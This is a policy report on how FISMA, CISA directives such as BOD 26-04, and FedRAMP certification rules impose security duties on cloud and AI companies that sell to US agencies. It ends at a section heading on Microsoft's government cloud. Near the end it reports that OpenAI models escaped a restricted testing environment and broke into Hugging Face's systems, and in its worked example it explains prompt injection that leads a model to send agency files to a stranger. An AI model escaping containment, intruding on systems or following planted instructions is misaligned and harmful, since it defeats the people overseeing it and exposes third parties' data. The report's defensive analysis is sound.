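# Reaching AI companies through federal network security rules and FedRAMP

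## What are FISMA, binding operational directives and FedRAMP, and whom do they bind?

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) is the US law that makes each federal agency responsible for protecting its information and the computer systems that hold it. Under FISMA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can send civilian agencies compulsory security instructions called binding operational directives. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the security of cloud services (software and computing that a company supplies over the internet) so that many agencies can rely on one assessment when they buy.

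These rules apply to federal agencies, so a company that sells nothing to the government can ignore them. Companies that do sell to it, including OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Anthropic, face the rules as conditions of the sale. Some of those companies also train the most capable AI models, so how far these conditions reach now matters for AI policy as well as for office computing.

### The duty on agencies, and the words that bring in contractors

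Section 3554 of the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* (2024) contains the central duty, which requires the head of each agency to protect information in proportion to the risk, and to the harm that would follow if someone read, used, altered, disrupted or destroyed it without permission. Congress defined information security by integrity (nobody has improperly changed the information), confidentiality, and availability to those who need it. The definition covers damage to information and systems, but not what a product might do to anybody else.

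Each agency must run a security program to meet this duty, test it at least once a year, and submit to a yearly evaluation by its inspector general or an outside auditor. It must also notify Congress within seven days of concluding that a major incident has occurred. Section 3502 of the U.S. Code defines "agency" broadly to include executive and military departments, government corporations and independent regulators. The definition excludes the Government Accountability Office, the Federal Election Commission, and government-owned facilities that contractors operate, including national defense laboratories.

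Vendors are affected because the agency head is responsible both for systems the agency runs and for those run "by a contractor of an agency or other organization on behalf of an agency". Suppose a benefits office feeds claimants' records into a company's chatbot to draft letters. The company then holds agency information on the agency's behalf, and the agency head is as responsible for protecting it as if it were on the agency's own servers. The head cannot meet that responsibility unless the company patches its software, keeps logs and reports break-ins.

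Yet section 3554 puts the duty on the agency head and gives no official the power to command the company. The company's obligations come from a contract it signed or some other condition of doing business it accepted. The phrase "on behalf of" also excludes systems that hold no agency information and do no agency work, even if it covers other systems with the same owner. For example, it could cover the servers an AI company uses to answer an agency's queries but not the cluster that trains the company's next model.

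### Who issues the orders

Section 3553 divides supervision of agencies between two officials. The director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets security and purchasing policy, writes the government-wide policies and enforces them. The Secretary of Homeland Security administers those policies day to day, which includes hunting for intruders inside federal systems, with or without the agency's permission, and issuing binding operational directives through CISA.

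The U.S. Code defines a binding operational directive as a "compulsory direction to an agency" to safeguard federal information and information systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. It can cover incident reporting, urgent repairs and "other operational requirements", a phrase that can be read somewhat broadly. Directives must follow OMB's policies, and OMB may revise or repeal any that do not. The Secretary may not issue a directive that conflicts with the federal security standards developed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Secretary also has no power to dictate what those standards contain.

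CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives* includes directives on email security (2017), policies for outsiders who report flaws (2020), flaws that attackers are known to exploit (2021) and cloud settings (2024). BOD 26-04, from 2026, covers which security updates to make first. The most instructive directive for a vendor is the 2017 one on Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. CISA's predecessor in the department ordered Kaspersky's federal customers, rather than the company itself, to remove the software. Since a 2019 amendment, section 3553 of the U.S. Code has also made clear that the Secretary need not notify any private entity before issuing a binding operational directive.

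The Secretary may issue an emergency directive when a threat, vulnerability or incident seriously endangers an agency's information security. The Secretary may then direct the agency head to take "any lawful action" on a system, and here Congress expressly included systems that another entity runs for the agency. This power has more restraints than the power to issue binding operational directives. The Secretary must give reasons and a duration, choose the least intrusive means available, keep the directive as short as practicable, and have procedures for notifying third parties who may be affected. The Secretary may demand repairs only to "that portion" of a contractor's system that the contractor uses or operates on the agency's behalf or with respect to the agency's information.

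Neither kind of directive applies to national security systems. The statute defines these as systems that involve intelligence, weapons, the command of military forces, or code-making and code-breaking for national security, as well as systems that are critical to military or intelligence missions or hold classified information. A payroll system does not qualify merely because a military mission depends on it. CISA's directives also do not apply to other Defense Department and intelligence agency systems if a breach would have a debilitating impact on the organization's mission. For those systems, the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence takes over OMB's policy-making role. In all these cases, the agency head still has a duty under section 3554, but CISA cannot direct how the head meets it.

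### FedRAMP, from memorandum to statute

Under FISMA alone, every agency would have to examine every cloud provider for itself, and FedRAMP exists to avoid that. The federal chief information officer created it by memorandum on December 8, 2011, when agencies mainly wanted to rent basic computing infrastructure. By the summer of 2024, agencies had reused FedRAMP approvals hundreds of times across more than 300 offerings, according to *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024). That memorandum, by OMB's then director, now governs the program.

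Congress had meanwhile given FedRAMP its own legal basis through the FedRAMP Authorization Act (2022), which became law on December 23 as part of the yearly defense bill. The Act placed the program in the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. A FedRAMP Board of up to seven officials from Defense, Homeland Security, GSA and other agencies sets the requirements for approval, which under the U.S. Code must be consistent with NIST's standards. The Act left OMB to decide the program's scope.

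OMB set FedRAMP's scope in Young's memorandum M-24-15 of July 25, 2024. The memorandum rescinded the 2011 document and, according to FedRAMP, created a new program under the old name. An agency must obtain a FedRAMP approval for any cloud service that creates, collects, processes, stores or maintains federal information "on its behalf", a phrase also found in FISMA. Young exempted search engines, social media, services that supply commercial information without collecting any from the government, and a few other categories, such as systems that only one agency uses. A chatbot into which officials type their working documents is hard to fit under any of these exemptions. Young also wrote that FedRAMP should not push companies into building separate products for the government, so that security improvements would reach their other customers too.

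The Act and M-24-15 use the older term, FedRAMP "authorization", which FedRAMP (2026) replaced with "certification" on May 4, 2026. The new term is harder to confuse with the authorization to operate, a separate decision that each agency still makes for itself.

### Certification and the agency's own decision

When a service holds a FedRAMP certification, an agency must presume that the security assessment behind it is adequate. By statute, the agency still keeps all of its responsibilities under FISMA, and its head may find a "demonstrable need" for security requirements beyond those in the certification. Under M-24-15, an agency may also set the presumption aside if it finds the assessment file wholly or substantially deficient, but it must record why. The presumption lasts only while the provider keeps up the continuous monitoring that FedRAMP requires, and it covers only uses at or below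 the sensitivity level for which the service qualified.

An agency official then decides whether to accept the risk of using the service for a particular purpose by issuing an authorization to operate. The presumption does not oblige the official to say yes. Young said that the FedRAMP director determines what risk is acceptable for a certification, while agency officials determine what is acceptable for their agency. The agency's decision can be slow. Rep. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat who follows the program, said companies still have to repeat work they did for FedRAMP, according to *FedRAMP Reauthorization Can Turn Recent Progress Into Lasting Reform*, a Fed Gov Today article sponsored by the software reseller Carahsoft. The article also describes certified products that wait because an agency has too few people to review the file.

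Outside assessors do much of the checking. The Act allows GSA to use independent assessment services to analyze and vouch for the material a provider submits. Every year, these firms must declare any foreign interest, influence or control, and they must report a change in foreign ownership or control within 48 hours. The provider remains accountable for the accuracy of everything in its file, whoever prepared it.

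### Two routes and four classes

A provider can get certified by two routes. Rev5, the older route, relies on written descriptions of security controls and normally requires an agency sponsor. 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025, relies on automated evidence that the service is meeting security goals from day to day, and the provider applies directly to FedRAMP. FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules for 2026, published in June of that year, have been optional since July 4 and become mandatory on January 1, 2027 (FedScoop, *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services*, 2026).

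The classes express how deep the assessment goes:

- **Class A** is the entry level, for pilot use. FedRAMP (2026) accepts a recent outside audit here, such as the SOC 2 Type II report that many software companies already buy, and makes review by one of its own recognized assessors optional.
- **Class B** roughly matches the old "low" level. Bennet (2026), in *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*, describes it as meant for light or small-scale services that agencies may not need for essential work.
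- **Class C** roughly matches "moderate" and suits common business software that a whole agency might use. Perplexity received the first full 20x certification at this level in November 2026, according to Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.
- **Class D** matches "high". For now only Rev5 offers it, and only with an agency's involvement. FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot a 20x version in late 2026 and to open it formally in early 2027.

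An AI company's choice of route depends partly on whether it runs its own infrastructure. FedRAMP intends 20x, the quicker route, for services built on cloud infrastructure that it has already certified, which includes AI models served from a rented, certified cloud. It describes Rev5 as currently the only option for a provider that runs its own infrastructure, such as an AI company that serves its models from its own data centers. According to FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Path*, the program stops accepting Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, so such a company could apply after that only if 20x had been expanded to cover it.

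### An expiry date in December 2027

The FedRAMP Authorization Act is temporary. Its final provisions remove the program's sections from the U.S. Code on December 23, 2027, five years after enactment. MeriTalk (2026) gave the date as September 30, 2027, the end of the fiscal year, but the wording of the repeal clause supports the December date.

Congress has begun work on reauthorizing FedRAMP but has not passed a bill. At an industry event on July 23, 2026, Walkinshaw said that House Oversight Committee members from both parties were working together on FedRAMP reform and that he expected reauthorization in 2027. He wanted it to address staffing and the gap between certification and agencies' authorizations to operate.

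A lapse would probably not end FedRAMP. The program ran for eleven years on an OMB memorandum alone, and the 2022 Act expressly left OMB's and Homeland Security's FISMA powers unchanged. A lapse would remove the statutory presumption of adequacy, the Board, and GSA's legal mandate. OMB could still ask agencies to keep trusting one another's assessments, as it did before 2022, but without an act of Congress behind the request.

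### Who may order what from whom

| Who | What they can require | From whom | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB | Compliance with security policy; use of FedRAMP for cloud services in scope | Agencies | Most of its powers here stop at national security systems |
| CISA | Action under binding operational and emergency directives | Civilian agencies | OMB policy and NIST standards |
| NIST | Nothing directly; it develops standards that the Secretary of Commerce issues | Agencies, through the Secretary | No power to enforce them |
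| GSA | Evidence and upkeep as the price of a FedRAMP certification | Cloud providers that apply | Cannot make a company apply |
| An agency | Security terms in contracts; additional protections where it shows a need | Its own contractors | Must presume a certified service's assessment adequate |
| A cloud provider | Nothing from the government | No one | Must meet its contracts and FedRAMP's rules to keep the business |
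| A company that sells nothing to the government | Nothing | No one | Owes nothing under FISMA or the FedRAMP Act |

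## How does an order to agencies become a duty for a cloud company?

On June 10, 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines for civilian agencies to fix security flaws in their systems. CISA had no authority to impose those deadlines on the companies whose cloud services the agencies use, but six days later FedRAMP announced that companies would have to meet similar deadlines to keep their certification.

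### What the White House asked of CISA

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 30 days to issue binding operational directives and other guidance through CISA. The guidance had to speed up the defense of civilian agencies' systems and expand federal programs that support AI-enabled defensive tools. It also had to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals obtain security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. Another part of the order, on voluntary government access to such models before release, does not rely on CISA's directives.

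BOD 26-04 followed eight days later. The order may have sped it up, but CISA had been giving agencies patching deadlines since at least 2019. Executive Gov, a trade news site, reported that the new directive revoked two earlier ones. A 2019 directive covered flaws in internet-facing systems, and a 2021 directive covered flaws attackers were already exploiting. CISA (2026) described its new directive as "harmonizing and improving" the two.

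CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) cites AI as a reason to patch quickly. When a software maker releases a patch, attackers can study what it changed, work out the flaw, and attack anyone who has not yet installed it. The directive warns that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react". CISA also pointed to AI's effect on the number of flaws that come to light, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, a post by lawyers at Covington. The deadlines depend on four factors, which do not include whether the vulnerable software is an AI product.

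### Four factors and a deadline

CISA asks four yes-or-no questions about each flaw. The definitions below come from *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide to the directive by CERT/CC, a security center at Carnegie Mellon University.

- Is the machine publicly exposed? It is if untrusted people, or people who have not logged in, can reach it over a public network such as the internet. Where the machine sits makes no difference.
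- Are attackers already exploiting the flaw? The test is whether the flaw appears in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog.
- Can an attacker automate the attack? The answer is yes only if a program can reliably do everything from finding targets and preparing the attack to delivering it and breaking in.
- Does a successful attacker gain partial or total control? Total control includes seeing all the information on the system. A small chance of total control counts as partial.

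The answers combine into 16 cases, and CERT/CC gives a deadline for each:

| Machine and attack | Not in KEV, partial control | Not in KEV, total control | In KEV, partial control | In KEV, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, cannot be automated | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not exposed, can be automated | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
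| Exposed, cannot be automated | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
| Exposed, can be automated | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and forensic triage |

An agency never has more than 14 days to fix a flaw in the catalog. It can have only three days to fix a flaw outside the catalog if the machine is exposed and an attacker can automate the attack and take total control. If the machine is not exposed and nobody can automate the attack, the agency may leave an unlisted flaw until the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, even if a successful attacker would control the whole machine.

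Forensic triage means checking whether someone broke in before a flaw was patched. CISA's implementation guidance, as Inside Privacy summarizes it, recommends a schedule that starts when CISA adds the flaw to the catalog. Each agency should decide within two hours whether the flaw calls for triage, then collect evidence before patching, because data in a computer's memory is lost when the power goes off. A report on what happened should be ready within 72 hours.

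The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". A three-day deadline depends on a patch existing, and the firm found nothing in the guidance about flaws without one. It also pointed out that attackers may be using a flaw before CISA lists it. The table partly addresses this by giving the most dangerous unlisted flaws three days. But an unlisted flaw that gives an attacker only partial control of an exposed machine may get 60 days, even while attackers are using it.

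Agencies may also struggle to answer the questions. CISA wrote that it publishes answers on exploitation, automation and control for every flaw with a CVE ID, the standard identifier for publicly known flaws. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and so has a commercial interest in the gap, put the coverage at only 45.8%. That would leave agencies to judge automation and control themselves for more than half of these flaws. An agency that has to work out whether its deadline is three days or 60 could lose part of the three days doing so.

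Agencies had until August 7, 2026 to update their policies and must start meeting the deadlines on December 7. According to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), CISA can watch their progress on a government dashboard, and agencies must automatically report there how they are dealing with cataloged flaws.

### Why the directive does not bind contractors

BOD 26-04 covers systems that contractors run for agencies, but it applies directly to the contractors only if their contracts say so, according to Inside Privacy. CISA told agencies to review their contracts and decide what changes they need to comply.

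Suppose a company hosts a benefits system for an agency under a contract that allows 30 days for urgent patches. If the company takes all 30 days to fix a flaw that the directive says must be fixed in three, the agency violates the directive even though the company has kept to its contract. The agency can prevent this by negotiating a new contract term. Wiley Rein expected contracting officers to start adding such terms to their statements of work, which set out what a contractor must do.

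This is slow if every agency has to do it with every supplier. A company may ask for more money, or agree to three days with one agency and ten with another. For cloud services, FedRAMP could set one condition for all its certified providers at once.

### FedRAMP's notice, six days later

FedRAMP (2026) responded on June 16 with notice NTC-0014, which made two sets of rules compulsory for every certified cloud service from December 7, 2026, the same day the agencies' deadlines begin. The Vulnerability Detection and Response rules cover finding and fixing flaws. The Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting rules cover judging how serious a flaw is and telling the people it affects.

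FedRAMP had not written these rules in six days. It proposed the first version in August 2025, used it for 20x from late that year, and ran an open trial for Rev5 providers from February to May 2026. The directive changed the timetable:

| | Plan before the directive | Plan after the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Rules become mandatory | June 1, 2027 | December 7, 2026 |
| Grace period ends | January 1, 2028 | March 7, 2027 |

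During the grace period, a provider that has not adopted the rules can stay certified under a corrective action plan, but FedRAMP will notify all agencies. After March 7, FedRAMP will revoke the certification. Mario Lunato of the cloud company Knox Systems and Chris Hughes of Resilient Cyber observed that FedRAMP had earlier promised to make this change, in their words, "slowly and gently". FedRAMP's timetable is still gentler for most of its other 2026 rules, which become mandatory for existing providers on January 1, 2027, with a grace period that lasts until the provider's next independent assessment.

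FedRAMP justified the hurry by saying that CISA "will not accept slow incremental adoption" of newer methods and that FedRAMP has to align with CISA's guidance. The older Rev5 process was too slow for BOD 26-04. It required monthly scans and gave providers 30 days from discovery to deal with high-risk flaws, 90 days for moderate ones and 180 for low ones. A high-risk flaw that appeared just after a scan could therefore remain open for about two months without the provider breaking a rule.

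FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) is labeled "Mandated by CISA BOD 26-04", but a cloud provider's legal duty comes from FedRAMP, not directly from the CISA directive. A company that gave up its certification would no longer have duties to FedRAMP under these rules, though its agency contracts might still contain similar terms.

### How closely the FedRAMP rules match the directive

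FedRAMP said it had confirmed with CISA that providers who follow the new rules will meet or exceed the directive's expectations for federal information. Its notice matches the rules to the directive's requirements. FedRAMP's list does not include the last row of the table below.

| BOD 26-04, for agencies | FedRAMP rules, for providers | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the machine is publicly exposed | Decide whether the flaw is likely reachable over the internet | FedRAMP's test is broader |
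| Check whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog | Judge whether an attacker could likely exploit it | FedRAMP also covers unlisted flaws |
| Decide whether an attacker can automate the attack | Assume so unless evidence suggests otherwise | FedRAMP is stricter |
| Decide whether an attacker gains partial or total control | Consider this among many other factors | FedRAMP is broader |
| Fix flaws in the KEV catalog by the deadline | Meet the same deadlines unless there are valid technical reasons not to | FedRAMP allows an exception |
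| Fix other flaws by the deadline | Keep reducing or removing the risk | FedRAMP is more flexible about the method |
| Carry out forensic triage in the most serious cases | No matching rule in the notice | Possible gap |

FedRAMP's broader test of exposure matters for cloud services because harmful data can reach servers that outsiders can't contact directly. For example, a stranger may be able to send a file to a company's public website, which then passes it to an internal server. An agency might class that server as unexposed, but a provider following FedRAMP's rule would have to consider whether the file could reach it.

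FedRAMP gives cloud providers more flexibility than agencies have. Agencies should normally install the available patch and contact CISA if a special case makes that severely difficult, according to Wiley Rein. A certified provider can decide for itself that it has a valid technical reason to miss a deadline for a cataloged flaw, then defend that decision later to FedRAMP and its customers. Whether this weakens the directive will depend on how often providers use the exception and how hard FedRAMP presses them on their reasons.

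FedRAMP's separate incident procedures require a provider to report suspected break-ins, but the purpose of forensic triage is to look for break-ins even when nobody suspects any.

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) lets a provider check a sample of effectively identical machines, as long as detection is no less effective. An AI company that runs the same software on thousands of servers would therefore not have to scan each one. The document also says that providers "SHOULD NOT" deploy new machines that have flaws listed in the KEV catalog. FedRAMP uses that term for a strong recommendation, which is weaker than "MUST NOT".

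Providers' reports then go back to the agencies. FedRAMP advises an agency to use them in its own repair plans, including when it has approved continued use of a service despite a flaw the provider has decided to accept. The agency needs to know about such decisions because its head remains responsible under FISMA.

### A worked example: a flaw in an AI chat service

In a hypothetical case, officials upload documents to a certified chat service for an AI model to summarize. A server on the public internet uses common software to convert the documents into text. Researchers announce that a specially prepared file can make this software run commands, and that the upload page accepts files from people who have not logged in.

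The server is publicly exposed, because any stranger can send it a file. An attacker can automate the attack by writing a program that searches for similar upload pages and sends the file to each one. The commands run with full privileges, so the attacker gains total control. CISA has not yet put the flaw in its catalog. Given these four facts, the directive's table sets a deadline of three days and does not require forensic triage.

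The next day, CISA learns of attacks on other companies and adds the flaw to the catalog. The flaw stays in the three-day deadline category, but the table now also calls for forensic triage. FedRAMP's rule on cataloged flaws also applies to the chat company, so the company must follow the directive's timeline unless it has a valid technical reason not to.

If no patch is ready, the company can reduce the risk by other means, such as switching off uploads or moving the conversion software to a closed network. FedRAMP's notice says a provider may do this until a flaw "no longer is automatable or internet-reachable", after which a full repair is unnecessary. CERT/CC's table is less generous. This is how the deadline for the same flaw, with total control, would change:

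| What the company achieves | Flaw not in KEV | Flaw in KEV |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
| Strangers can no longer reach the server | 60 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
| Attackers can no longer automate the attack | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
| Both | Next major upgrade | 14 days |

A company that takes the server off the internet before CISA lists the flaw gets almost two more months to fix it. If CISA has already listed the flaw, the same step adds no time unless it also stops attackers from automating the attack. Nothing in the table allows a company to leave a cataloged flaw unfixed permanently. A provider that relied only on the wording of FedRAMP's notice could misjudge this, and would be safer treating mitigation as a way to get more time to fix a flaw.

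The example uses common software because CISA's catalog and ratings depend on CVE IDs. Companies often fix flaws in their own hosted code without requesting a CVE ID. CISA would then have no rating for the flaw, and an agency would depend on the provider's own evaluation under FedRAMP's rules.

Some flaws specific to AI could also fit the four questions. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone hides instructions in a document, and the model follows them when it reads it. If the instructions caused the chat service to send an agency's files to a stranger, the flaw would be a security flaw like any other. A model that explains to its own user how to make a toxin is much harder to classify. The user has gained no control over the service and has seen none of the agency's information, so the directive's questions barely apply. That problem calls for a safety requirement, and BOD 26-04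 contains only security requirements.

### Emergency directives reach providers much faster

BOD 26-04 led to a standing rule, with months for cloud companies to prepare. Emergency directives reach them as urgent instructions to check particular equipment, fix it and report back.

CISA's Emergency Directive 26-03 concerned flaws in Cisco equipment that manages traffic between networks. On the evening of February 25, 2026, FedRAMP emailed every provider in its marketplace (*Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems*, 2026). Providers had until 5 p.m. on February 27, about 47 hours, to find any affected equipment within the part of their systems that FedRAMP had assessed, install Cisco's updates and submit a form. Those that found no affected equipment still had to submit the form. FedRAMP said CISA had set the timeline.

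In April, an update to Emergency Directive 25-03 required more. It dealt with Cisco firewalls in which attackers had planted malware. FedRAMP (2026) told providers on April 23 to look for signs of a break-in and, if they found none, to install the updates by the following night. They then had until April 29 to unplug each device's power supply, because an ordinary reboot would not remove the malware, and to report what they had done.

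These notices rest legally on FedRAMP's conditions for certification, although they look like direct government orders and a provider would be unwise to treat them as anything less. They apply only to the assessed system, so the April notice would not have required an AI company to disconnect the same kind of firewall on a separate training cluster, although a sensible security team would have done so anyway.

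FedRAMP collects providers' answers once and shares them with agencies, and *Responding to CISA Emergency and Binding Operational Directives* asks agencies not to contact certified providers separately. This saves a provider from answering the same question dozens of times, but it only works if providers reply. In October 2025, after an emergency directive on devices made by the company F5, FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) told agencies to assume that a provider was unaffected if it had not replied. That was risky because a missing reply could easily have meant that nobody had opened the email. FedRAMP (2026) later acknowledged that its messages about Emergency Directive 25-03 had "systematically failed to reach" providers because of badly kept inboxes, and it introduced rules and tests to make sure that someone was reading the messages.

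### A directive about settings

CISA's *BOD 25-01*, issued in December 2024, governs how agencies set up the cloud products they already use and puts no duty on the cloud company. It required agencies to list their cloud accounts by February 21, 2025, install CISA's tools for checking the settings by April 25, and apply all the mandatory settings by June 20. CISA had finished settings only for Microsoft Office 365 at the time. An agency official may accept the risk of departing from a setting but must explain the departure to CISA.

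Microsoft's duties did not change, since each agency had to alter its own account. But CISA can extend the directive to another product by publishing settings for it. If it published settings for an AI chat service, it could require agencies to restrict who may log in, or to switch off connections to outside software, wherever the product offered those controls. A company whose product lacked them might feel some pressure to add them for its federal customers, but CISA could not use the directive to force it to.

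### What agencies must do about uncertified services

An agency that uses a cloud service without FedRAMP certification can't rely on the shared arrangement. FedRAMP makes the agency itself responsible for collecting the provider's response to each directive. The agency must also check which version its staff are using, because many companies run separate commercial and federal versions. For example, an AI company might hold a certification for its government chat service while officials in one office use the ordinary commercial version. That office could not rely on the company's report to FedRAMP for information about the version it uses.

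Under BOD 26-04, the agency also has to make sure it can meet the patching deadlines on the uncertified service, which it does mainly through its contract. The contract might require the company to fix flaws within three, 14 or 60 days according to the directive's table, preserve evidence for forensic triage, and report its progress. Without such terms, the agency has to rely on the company's goodwill or stop using the service.

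The Department of Veterans Affairs clarified in July 2026 that a cloud vendor does not need an existing FedRAMP certification to win one of its contracts (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). OMB's policy on FedRAMP approval still applies, but in such cases the contract comes before the approval, which makes the contract a natural place to put the directive's deadlines.

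### How far providers have got

In a July test of cloud providers' security inboxes, FedRAMP required providers to confirm that they would adopt the vulnerability rules by December 7. Providers should tell their agency customers before switching to the new rules and update any agreement on how they report security problems, according to FedRAMP's *How should cloud service providers transition from the traditional POA&M process*.

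On November 10, FedRAMP announced in notice NTC-0017 that it would use another inbox test to collect information on providers' progress, and described the corrective action it planned. By December 1, less than a week before the rules were due to take effect, it had published no results in its public notices, so there is no public figure for how many providers are ready. That day, FedRAMP also published plans to close out all remaining Rev5 certifications, so many of the companies now changing how they handle flaws will soon have to change their route to certification too.

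Some providers have objected that they lack the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded in July that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly should not be allowed to sell to federal agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). His remarks came after OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

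That incident is better evidence for Waterman's point about speed than for patching deadlines. The models used previously unknown flaws, so there was no patch to install and no entry in CISA's catalog. Faster patching helps against attackers who exploit published flaws, which is the danger CISA described in June. Against an AI system that finds new flaws, a provider also has to notice the intrusion and contain it. FedRAMP's new rules call for providers to look for weaknesses continuously, which may help, but the three-day deadline in BOD 26-04 cannot start running until somebody knows about the flaw.

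## What happens to a provider that does not comply?

FedRAMP's own penalties all concern the certification. It can demand a plan for keeping it, mark it publicly as troubled, or take it away. An agency can go further and stop using the service, and the government can go to court if somebody lied. From the mildest penalty to the most severe:

| Penalty | Who acts | What the provider risks |
|---|---|---|
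| Corrective action plan | FedRAMP | A deadline, and a warning to its agency customers |
| "In Remediation" status | FedRAMP | Its reputation with every buyer who looks it up |
| Revocation | FedRAMP | The certification, and the presumption that its security assessment is adequate |
| Loss of an authorization to operate | The agency | That agency's business |
| False Claims Act suit | The Justice Department or a whistleblower | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim |
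| Criminal fraud charges | The Justice Department | Fines, and prison for individuals |

### Plans, public listing and revocation

A corrective action plan is a written commitment to fix a problem by a set date. FedRAMP will accept such plans from providers that miss this December's vulnerability deadline, but only until March. Mondaq's *FedRAMP solicits public comment on overhaul to incident communications procedures* describes a similar process that FedRAMP proposed in spring 2026 for providers that do not know or follow its incident-reporting rules. They would submit a plan, get a three-month grace period, and then face possible revocation. According to Crowell's *Time for a Change*, the last grace periods under the 2026 rules end on February 1, 2028, and services that still do not comply will lose their certification.

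Buyers can now see some compliance problems on FedRAMP's public marketplace. On July 17, 2026, FedRAMP added a status called "FedRAMP Certified (In Remediation)", a marker for corrective action plans, and a history of each certification. A provider in remediation is still certified and can keep selling, but competitors can cite the listing when they pitch to buyers.

Revocation removes the shared assessment but does not shut off the service, so officials at each agency must decide whether they can justify continuing to use it. The company may still be able to bid for work, since Edwards reported that Veterans Affairs will award cloud contracts to vendors that are not yet certified. However, the penalty could reach beyond a single product. Foster (2026) warned in *Navigating FedRAMP Rev 5 BIRs in 2026* that corrective measures go as far as banning a provider from obtaining FedRAMP approvals.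 Foster works for Coalfire, a firm whose business is assessing cloud providers.

### False statements

The False Claims Act is a civil law against knowingly billing the government on false pretenses, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The Act therefore does more to punish dishonesty about security than poor security. If a provider misses a three-day patching deadline and admits it, it may have to write a corrective action plan. If it falsely tells its customers that it installed the patch and keeps invoicing them, it risks a lawsuit.

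In March 2025 the defense contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a civil case under the Act. It acknowledged that it had used an outside company to host its email without making sure that the host met requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's moderate level. It had also reported a score of 104 out of 110 for its own security controls to the Defense Department, and left that score in place for almost a year after a consultant put the true figure at minus 142. MORSECORP was buying a cloud service, not selling one, but the Act applies to sellers in the same way. It was one of several companies to settle cybersecurity cases that year, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOJ brings individual criminal charges for FedRAMP fraud*.

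The criminal case concerns a cloud platform that the US Army and other agencies used. On December 9, 2025, a federal grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at a contractor in Virginia, for major government fraud, wire fraud and obstructing federal audits, according to the Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025). The alleged scheme ran from about March 2020 to at least November 2021. Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) identified the contractor as Accenture Federal Services.

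Prosecutors allege that Hillmer hid the platform's deficiencies from its outside assessors and told colleagues to conceal its true state during demonstrations. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, a ProPublica investigation by Dudley and Burke (2026), reports that Hillmer has pleaded not guilty. No verdict has been reported.

### Ten providers that did not answer their email

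FedRAMP's tests of security inboxes are the clearest public record of how it uses the threat of revocation. FedRAMP (2025) wrote the rules behind these tests after its emergency messages failed to get through. The rules took effect on January 5, 2026 for services on both certification routes, and also placed duties on FedRAMP.

FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026) reports that the first test, on March 9, went to 635 services and only 80% responded. The providers of the remaining services, roughly 127, might not have seen a real emergency message. Moderate-level services, the largest group, had the lowest response rate, at 77%. FedRAMP nevertheless concluded that the system was "working as intended".

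A grace period ended on July 1, and the test that began on July 7 was the first with immediate consequences. 652 services responded and ten did not. FedRAMP sent four follow-up emails, searched its own records for other contacts, and asked the services' agency customers to help. On July 22 it published the names of the ten services. They included products from well-known suppliers such as Accenture Federal Services, CGI Federal, Forcepoint and Aruba Networks, as well as a security robot and the system of the National Resident Matching Program, which places new doctors in hospitals.

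The ten had until 3 p.m. on August 4 to send FedRAMP a corrective action plan, or it would revoke their certifications on August 5. They had to carry out the plan by August 31. Providers that had answered late also had to send a plan by August 4. FedRAMP had already told all agencies about these providers, but it promised not to name them publicly if they met the deadline.

FedRAMP has not announced what happened to the ten companies after August 5. Neither its public notices through December 1 nor its changelog through November 16 mentions any revocations from the test. The companies may all have sent plans in time, and their marketplace pages may record the outcome. But FedRAMP publicized the threat far more than the result, and a penalty deters other companies better if they can see that FedRAMP carried it out.

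FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, was also absent that day. FedRAMP had told the providers to copy him on their emails, but GSA put him on leave on July 31 over a LinkedIn post criticizing the hiring preference for veterans. He returned in late August, according to *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave* (Will, 2026).

The rise from 80% to 99% suggests that the threat of revocation works, although repeated practice and the reminders must have helped too. But FedRAMP was only asking providers to complete a web form, and a provider that will do that to keep its certification may still resist redesigning its product.

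### Microsoft's government cloud

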